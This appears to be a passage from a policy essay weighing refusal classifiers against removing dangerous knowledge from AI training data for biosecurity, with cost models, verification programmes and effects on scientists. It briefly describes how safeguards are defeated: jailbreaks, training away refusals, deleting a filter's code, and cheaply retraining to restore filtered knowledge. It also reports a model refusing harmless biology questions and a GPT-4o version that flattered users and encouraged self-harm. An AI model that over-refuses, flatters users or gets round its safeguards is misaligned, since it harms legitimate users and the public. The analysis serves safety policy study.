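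Restoring removed knowledge to some users also changes the comparison. If users who send a share *r* of the dual-use requests get the knowledge back, removal denies *cB* + (1 − *r*)*U* + *H*, and refusal denies fewer requests only when (*v* − *r*)*U* > (*f* − *c*)*B*. With *v* at 60%, removal denies fewer once *r* passes about 43%. A developer that used the same checks for both approaches could make *r* equal to *v*, and the better approach would then be the one that made fewer mistakes on harmless requests. This assumes that restored knowledge is as useful as knowledge the model always had, which nobody has shown for difficult research.

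### Removing only the highest-risk knowledge

Marshall and colleagues' proposal combines the approaches by removing the highest-risk material and opening dual-use material to verified scientists. If removing *H* alone spoils a share *c*′ of harmless requests, the combined policy denies

(*f* + *c*′)*B* + (1 − *v*)*U* + *H*

With *c*′ at 0.05%, the combined policy denies 22,785 requests, only 485 more than refusal alone, but an attacker who gets past the classifier reaches a model that was never trained on the most dangerous material. The developer might then narrow the classifier's safety margin. If that lowered *f* from 1% to 0.9%, the combined policy would deny 21,815 requests, fewer than refusal alone.

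The policy depends on a precise filter. If the filter also removes the dual-use material and *c*′ rises to 0.5%, verified scientists gain nothing from verification, and the classifier still blocks harmless requests. The total is then 44,550, which is worse than either approach alone.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering niche scientific topics out of training data does not give durable protection. They also point out that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

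Detachable modules might help, because a developer could delete the module containing the highest-risk material and switch on another for verified scientists. Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 in a small model trained on children's stories, and the model still performed almost normally on the topics they left switched on. Higher-risk and lower-risk virology are probably much harder to separate than two kinds of story.

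### What the count leaves out

The count gives every denied request equal weight. Linder and colleagues would instead have developers consider how much a request could improve a system's security, how often legitimate users make it, and how technically difficult it is. Difficulty matters because an expert answer lets many defenders do work they could not do alone, while an easy answer may add little to what a web search would find.

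If a dual-use answer is worth *w* times as much as a harmless one, refusal does better than removal when *wvU* > (*f* − *c*)*B*. When *w* is 10, this holds if verified users send more than 1.7% of the dual-use requests. If *w* is a quarter, perhaps because the answers are easy to find in published papers, the threshold rises to 67%.

Verification also takes time and requires users to give up some privacy. Suppose 580 people send the 17,400 verified requests, 30 each. Refusal would keep its advantage unless verification were as much trouble to each person as about 22 denied requests. A scientist with one question might reasonably skip verification, but one who uses the model every day would probably complete it.

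Sending flagged requests to a weaker model reduces the harm that refusal does to legitimate users. If the weaker model's answers are half as valuable as the ones they replace, the 9,700 harmless requests wrongly flagged by the classifier result in the same loss as 4,850 complete refusals, which equals the collateral loss from removal in the example. This fallback doesn't help with removal, because a model with a gap in its knowledge can't reliably detect which requests to pass on.

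### Adding expected harm

Answering everything would be the best policy if denied requests were the only measure, so the comparison must also include the harm that misusers do.

Suppose that for every million legitimate requests there are *A* serious attempts at misuse, that a share *s* of these succeed with the model's help, and that each success does as much harm as denying *L* legitimate requests. A policy's total harm, measured in denied legitimate requests per million, is the number it denies plus *sAL*. Let *A* be 10, and let *s* be 5% under refusal, 1% under removal and 1.5% under the combined policy.

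| Policy | Requests denied | Cost if *L* = 10,000 | Cost if *L* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 22,300 | 27,300 | 72,300 |
| Removal | 34,850 | 35,850 | 44,850 |
| Combined | 22,785 | 24,285 | 37,785 |

Removal has a lower cost than refusal when *L* exceeds about 31,000. The combined policy has the lowest cost in both columns, but only because of the assumption that nearly all the serious harm comes from the highest-risk material. If attackers could do almost as much harm with dual-use knowledge, the combined policy's *s* would be close to that of refusal.

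Anderljung and Hazell published a formula for this tradeoff. It multiplies together the ratio of misuses to uses, the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use, and a measure of how well the restriction targets misuse. The result is roughly the ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile when this ratio is above 1.

This formula is better for judging one restriction than for choosing between two. With *L* at 100,000, and assuming every attempt would succeed without safeguards, refusal scores about 43 and removal about 28. Yet removal has the lower total cost, because the extra harm it prevents is about three times the extra benefit it destroys.

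Any real value for *L* is very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

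Suppose that removal prevented 1% more of this added harm than refusal did, a benefit of $1 billion a year. If people sent 100 billion legitimate requests a year in the same proportions as the example, removal would deny about 1.26 billion more of them than refusal would. Removal would be worth it only if each of those extra denials cost the user less than about 80 cents. A denied request might cost a student less than that, but it could cost a drug developer far more.

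The 80-cent figure depends on Righetti's estimate of total deaths in this scenario, which has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Forecasts also change with new evidence. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters who saw the results slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial.

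### When the developer publishes the weights

The case for removing knowledge is strongest for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off a model's external filters, train away its refusals and share the altered copy. The developer can't check users' identities, monitor their activity or recall the model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

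In the formulas, *v* falls to zero, and *s* approaches 100% for attackers who know how to alter a model. Many attackers would not need to alter one, because no open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' test refused more than 47.1% of the risky questions.

Honest users can strip out refusals as well, so a well-equipped security firm loses little when an open-weight model refuses. The refusals mostly affect people who run the model as published. For such models, removal leads to lower expected harm, although refusal could still deny fewer requests.

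*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that for the largest models this harm would come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But a group that has modified a model can share it, and others then need only the means to run it.

British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot made cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro so that releasing it would not extend what freely available models could do.

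The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging such a decision by a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. Kimi scored 4.7 percentage points lower than that with the cuts, and would have scored 4.8 points higher without them. By this measure, about half of the ability that Moonshot removed was already available elsewhere. With precise enough control over the result, Moonshot could have left defenders more of Kimi's ability without extending what open models could do. Defenders can also download DeepSeek's model, so they lost less than Kimi's score suggests.

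Removing knowledge from an open-weight model protects people only if that knowledge is hard to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that further training on viral proteins restored almost all the performance lost to filtering. The computing power cost only $47 to $79, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The paper estimates that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training data.

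The same low price helps legitimate users. A virologist with some programming skill could restore a protein model for less than the cost of many laboratory supplies, though the model would perform slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Removal in this case therefore does little to hinder virologists or to protect against a capable attacker. It mainly hinders people who lack the skill or the data, including some legitimate users.

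### The case for removal

O'Brien and colleagues make the best case for removal, and extend it to closed models. They expect that some attacks will always get past classifiers, but a successful jailbreak releases much less if the model never learned the dangerous material. A developer also has strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model withstands many kinds of tampering, whereas a record of refusals shows only that it usually declines. Running their filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

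O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They rely instead on dangerous training data being scarce. That argument is more convincing for detailed weapons knowledge than for viral protein sequences, which are in public databases.

They also expect filters to become more precise with ordinary engineering. This would reduce collateral loss, but it would not help the vaccine designer, who needs some of the same facts as the attacker. In the main example, a perfect filter would lower the number of requests denied under removal from 34,850 to 30,000, still well above the 22,300 denied under refusal. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test to define what their filter should remove and did not try to settle the dual-use cases, where most of the loss to legitimate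 users occurs.

### The case for refusal

Wybitul's argument for refusal starts from dual-use cases, where refusal can depend on who is asking. Wybitul expects this to matter more as models improve, because their value to professionals and the danger of misuse will grow.

Developers can also correct mistakes in a refusal system more easily than mistakes in data filtering, which may last until they train another model. They can retrain a classifier without retraining the model, and they can withdraw a closed model. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the newer one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

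Expert forecasts partly support this view. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep leading models' weights closed and make the models resist jailbreaks, and if companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders.

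Those measures would cancel about 90% of the added risk without removing any knowledge from the models. But the forecast gives only their combined effect, and DNA screening would work just as well alongside removal, so we can't tell how much refusal contributes. The specialists had also underestimated AI. Most did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

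Refusal also depends on verification that works, and Marshall and colleagues warn that institutions differ in how well they supervise research. They add that a strict model protects little if attackers can use an equally capable permissive one. This weakens the case for removal just as much, because either approach restricts legitimate users of the strict model while attackers can switch to the permissive one.

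Anderljung and Hazell discuss a chemistry case in which two researchers reversed a setting in a drug discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, an old laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through a controlled service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists developing countermeasures. The researchers had built their program from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build another, but Anderljung and Hazell answer that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do harm.

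## Who bears the cost of each approach

A policy that denies few requests in total can still deny most of what one group needs. If a drug company and a self-taught biologist ask the same dual-use question, a verification programme may allow the company to get an answer but exclude the biologist. The table summarises what each group of legitimate users is likely to lose.

| Group | Refusal for everyone | Refusal with verification | Removal |
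|---|---|---|---|
| Large institutions | Dual-use answers, though they can pay for alternatives | Staff time | Dual-use answers, unless they retrain a model |
| Small laboratories | Dual-use answers, with fewer alternatives | More time per person, and sometimes privacy | Dual-use answers, usually with no way to restore them |
| Independent researchers | Dual-use answers | Most dual-use biology, but less in security | Dual-use answers, even from models they run themselves |
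| Students | Some harmless answers near the boundary | Little changes unless a university applies | Accuracy in introductory subjects, often unnoticed |
| Clinicians | Occasional answers about poisons and infections | Little changes unless a hospital applies | Accuracy about infections, often unnoticed |
| Researchers whose credentials a programme doesn't recognise | As much as their peers elsewhere | Answers that their peers can get | As much as their peers elsewhere |

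The middle column depends on each programme's eligibility rules, which are stricter in biology than in security.

### Large institutions and small laboratories

Large institutions usually get access first. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. The first partners included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply, and those without an enterprise account could use a workspace run by OpenAI. These changes made access more realistic for small companies.

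The paperwork for trusted access suits organisations with compliance staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for biologists who want to use the company's mainline models. It asks customers to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer pays OpenAI's costs. A drug company already employs people to do this work, but a laboratory of four would have to assign it to one of its scientists.

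If the application for access and the legal review take 40 hours in total, that is 12 minutes for each scientist in a company of 200, but ten hours for each member of a four-person laboratory. The laboratory might reasonably decide that access isn't worth the time, and it would then be missing from any count of rejected applicants.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan that offers laboratories at US universities an easier route to access, with free seats. The principal investigator or another designated leader must apply, so junior researchers depend on that person to do it. The plan doesn't include API access, which limits how far a laboratory can build the model into its own software. OpenAI also gives some approved organisations only the Discovery tier, which has an older model and stricter monitoring than the Research tier.

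Anthropic has done more to lower the price for scientists than to loosen restrictions. In August it offered them 10,000 seats for a year, either free or at $15 a month, but kept Fable's block on professional biology. The principal investigator had to work at an academic or non-profit institution, so a two-person biotechnology company didn't qualify.

### Independent researchers, students and clinicians

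An independent security researcher can get access much more easily than an independent biologist. Individuals with a paid Claude plan can apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, though Mythos costs extra on the cheapest plan. Access may also depend on which tool they use Claude through. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, an undated thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user doing defensive work asked how to apply and was told that only enterprise teams could. Anthropic's current terms direct users of such tools to ask the tool's provider for an enrolment link, so an eligible person may still be unable to enrol if the provider doesn't offer one.

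OpenAI's biology programmes accept only organisations, and an applicant's research must fit its institution's mission. On its sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promises to contact people if their organisation may be eligible. An unaffiliated biologist would probably struggle to qualify with either company.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without proper biosafety measures. Most of them mean no harm, but they can still cause an accident. This risk is a good reason to ask about someone's facilities before explaining how to grow a pathogen, but a weaker reason to refuse a computational biologist who never handles one.

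Students can sometimes get access through a university, because OpenAI's approved uses include scientific education under institutional supervision. Students studying independently get the public model. Students usually want harmless material, so they benefit more from a precise classifier than from a verification programme. Removal is a bigger risk for them, because it can damage a model's knowledge of introductory virology and they may not know enough to spot the model's mistakes.

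Clinicians are in a similar position. OpenAI's terms cover clinical and public-health work, but organisations have to apply, and a hospital may see little reason to if its doctors need restricted answers only a few times a year. Those occasions are hard to predict, and a doctor treating an unusual poisoning at night can't wait for a contract. A good fallback for users outside the programme matters more to her than how generous the programme is.

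### Researchers outside the United States

Some programmes treat equally qualified people differently because of where they work. OpenAI's academic plan is only for US universities, so a virology laboratory in Nairobi or Birmingham has to apply under a business or enterprise agreement. Public agencies can get OpenAI's biodefense access only if they belong to the United States or one of its allies.

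Government decisions can affect access more than a company's rules do. During the US export ban on Anthropic's models, foreign scientists could not regain access to Fable 5, whatever their credentials. Even after the ban ended, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

Anthropic's cyber programme is more open. It accepts passports and national identity cards, and its published terms exclude no nationality. It asks testing firms for evidence such as British and American accreditations, which a firm in Brazil or Vietnam may have had no reason to obtain. But that firm could qualify with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, which researchers anywhere can earn. The top tier is harder to join, because a foreign power company would have to let the US government help decide whether it could use the model to test its own grid.

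These limits address a real danger. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give its weapons scientists real passports and university posts, so a developer might reasonably trust some countries' documents less than others'. That distrust mainly burdens scientists who have nothing to do with weapons.

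### What approved users give up

Approved users may also have to wait for access. Anthropic's target for its lowest cyber tier is two days, but people who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos. Applicants can't correct an application after submitting it. OpenAI treats approval and activation as separate steps, so a laboratory may be approved some time before it can use the model. These delays could matter a great deal during a cyberattack or an outbreak, though they hardly matter for a five-year project.

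They also give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that an outside company, Persona, handles the checks. Anthropic states that it uses the information only to confirm identity. A researcher must therefore trust both companies with her documents, and Anthropic can also link her name to her questions.

Unverified users are still subject to monitoring. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) provides for monitoring all users and allows the company to limit or close an account when it suspects a violation. Verification adds a link to the user's legal identity and, for many users, compulsory data retention.

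Poorer laboratories may get weaker privacy protection. The privacy and security arrangements in OpenAI's enterprise contracts don't automatically apply to its academic plan, and approval to use GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining data. A university laboratory with unpublished results might therefore get the model free but have less control over its data than a drug company that pays.

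Remaining unverified can also make a researcher's results harder to reproduce, because a classifier may send one step of an analysis to a weaker model, and the result then depends on both models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences. The guide describes Anthropic's life sciences programme as invitation-only in September, so many researchers could not avoid this extra work at the time.

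OpenAI can suspend any approved user's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and can change its biology terms by posting a new version. This lets it act quickly against misuse, but makes the model risky to rely on for a long project. A laboratory that loses access halfway through may have to redo work with another model.

Applicants who disagree with an access decision have little recourse. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply, but its terms don't mention an appeal. OpenAI tells GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow their decision notice or contact its support staff. OpenAI's *Request access* adds only that a rejected organisation may be eligible later. Neither company offers the kind of independent review that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data.

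Neither company's programme pages give a rejection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether a programme admits nearly every qualified applicant or only a favoured few. This gap is serious because the choice between refusal and removal depends heavily on how many dual-use requests come from verified users. A rejection rate would still leave out people who never applied, so a more useful figure would be the share of working virologists or penetration testers who have access, broken down by country and size of institution.

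### Moving to another model

A scientist whose request is refused may use a different model. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick tried this in September 2026 and published the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Their question came from clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. Most of the DNA is the patient's own, so laboratories can use saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open the human cells, and then an enzyme to destroy the DNA that spills out. Quick asked how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in very salty solutions.

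Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models searched the literature and wrote reports. Quick, an expert molecular biologist, marked them. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%. All the reports were factually accurate. The weaker ones mainly failed to question doubtful claims in the papers the models had read.

The test used one prompt, graded only by the person who wrote it, and Constantinides and Quick don't mention hiding the models' names from him. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 85% at their maximum effort settings, while Opus 5 ran one level lower. At that level, Kimi matched Opus 5 and the other three scored 60% to 70%. The test shows that Quick could get a good answer to this question without Opus 5.5, but not that open models are better at biology.

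Switching to DeepSeek was also cheap. Its best report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, while Opus 5's took over seven minutes and cost $2.15. Constantinides and Quick conclude that researchers in areas Anthropic's classifier considers risky need a backup model. They also found Claude's safeguards inconsistent. Opus refused to explain a *k*-mer, a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

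It is unclear how many users switch models, and there seem to be no public figures on how many biologists have left. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would send biology, chemistry and security questions to an older model, but people who complain often stay. Users who get the most refusals have the strongest reason to leave, so strict safeguards probably move some of them to models with weaker safeguards.

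Attackers can also switch models. One permissive model answered 95% of BioTIER's risky questions, so an attacker who needs only that level of help has little reason to try to get past Claude's safeguards. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose any model or train away its refusals, while defenders have to use what their organisations allow. They didn't study how attackers choose, but the argument is plausible. For example, a hospital may forbid its security staff from sending data to an unapproved service, but its attackers don't have to follow that rule.

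An attacker who needs the strongest model can't easily switch to a more permissive one. The protection from a strict refusal therefore depends on how much better the strict model is than the best permissive alternative, and so does much of the honest user's loss. If the two models are equally good at a task, refusing stops almost no attackers, and honest users have to switch models or, if their employer won't let them, go without an answer. If the strict model is far better, refusing gives more protection but also does more harm to legitimate work. Developers could compare their models with open ones on each subject and relax the restrictions where there is little difference.

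Public safety also suffers when users leave. Gounder describes five scientists whose worrying research Anthropic found because they were using Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen the conversations. A biologist who switches to such a model after being wrongly refused becomes harder to distinguish from someone who has something to hide.

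### Where the losses from removal fall

Removal requires no one to apply for access, and it treats a scientist at Moderna and a hobbyist identically. A virologist in a country that no verification programme recognises loses no more than a colleague in Boston who studies the same virus. This equal treatment is an advantage for people whom verification excludes, but it is achieved by denying the knowledge to everyone else as well.

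The losses still vary greatly by subject. Most people who use a filtered model will never ask about the missing material, while a few specialists may find the model useless for their main work. The loss varies even among virologists, as it did between HIV and influenza in the protein-model tests.

People who run models themselves are the other main losers, because developers have the strongest reason to remove knowledge from open-weight models. Some run their own models to keep patient records private. Others can't afford a subscription or can't get into a verification programme. All the alternatives Quick tried were open-weight. If their developers had removed everything near pathogen biology, he might have had only Opus 5 left.

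Refusal and removal can compound each other's costs. Suppose companies with closed models answer dual-use questions only for verified users, while developers of open-weight models remove the same material. A large institution can pass verification, and it may have the staff and data to retrain an open model. An independent researcher may be able to do neither. Removal would then widen the gap between them, even though it applies equally to both.

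Removal might also allow a developer to release an open-weight model that it would have withheld. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, and defenders who can't join a programme are better off with a slightly weaker Kimi than with none. Whether removal helps or harms these users depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

### Patients and the public

Most people affected by these decisions never send a request to an AI model. GovAI expects most AI-assisted biology to bring real benefits in medicine and public health, and patients receive those benefits whether or not they use AI. Some of these benefits come from research that sounds alarming. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a filter blocks similar work today, the researcher doesn't get an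 answer, and future patients may miss out on a treatment they never knew was possible.

The size of that loss is hard to estimate. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research* repeats OpenAI's figures that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval in the United States, and that 300 million people worldwide have rare diseases and are waiting for better treatments. But OpenAI considers GPT-Rosalind most useful in early discovery, and a better answer about a protein does little to shorten the clinical trials that make up much of a drug's development. A week's delay in the laboratory may not delay a treatment by a week, though a refusal that makes a team abandon an idea could do much more harm.

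Hospital patients can be harmed by safeguards that are too strict or too loose, but they have no say in setting them. If a model refuses to help a hospital's security staff analyse malware during an attack, the delay may keep doctors from records they need. The same patients would suffer if a model helped the attacker break in.

The public also bears the risk of accidents by legitimate users. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as more frequent than misuse but usually less severe. Wider access could therefore cause harm even if verification kept out everyone who intended misuse. Checking users' identities would not reduce this risk, but checking their laboratories' biosafety might. Biosafety checks would add to the burden on small laboratories unless a government or university paid for the training and equipment they need to pass.
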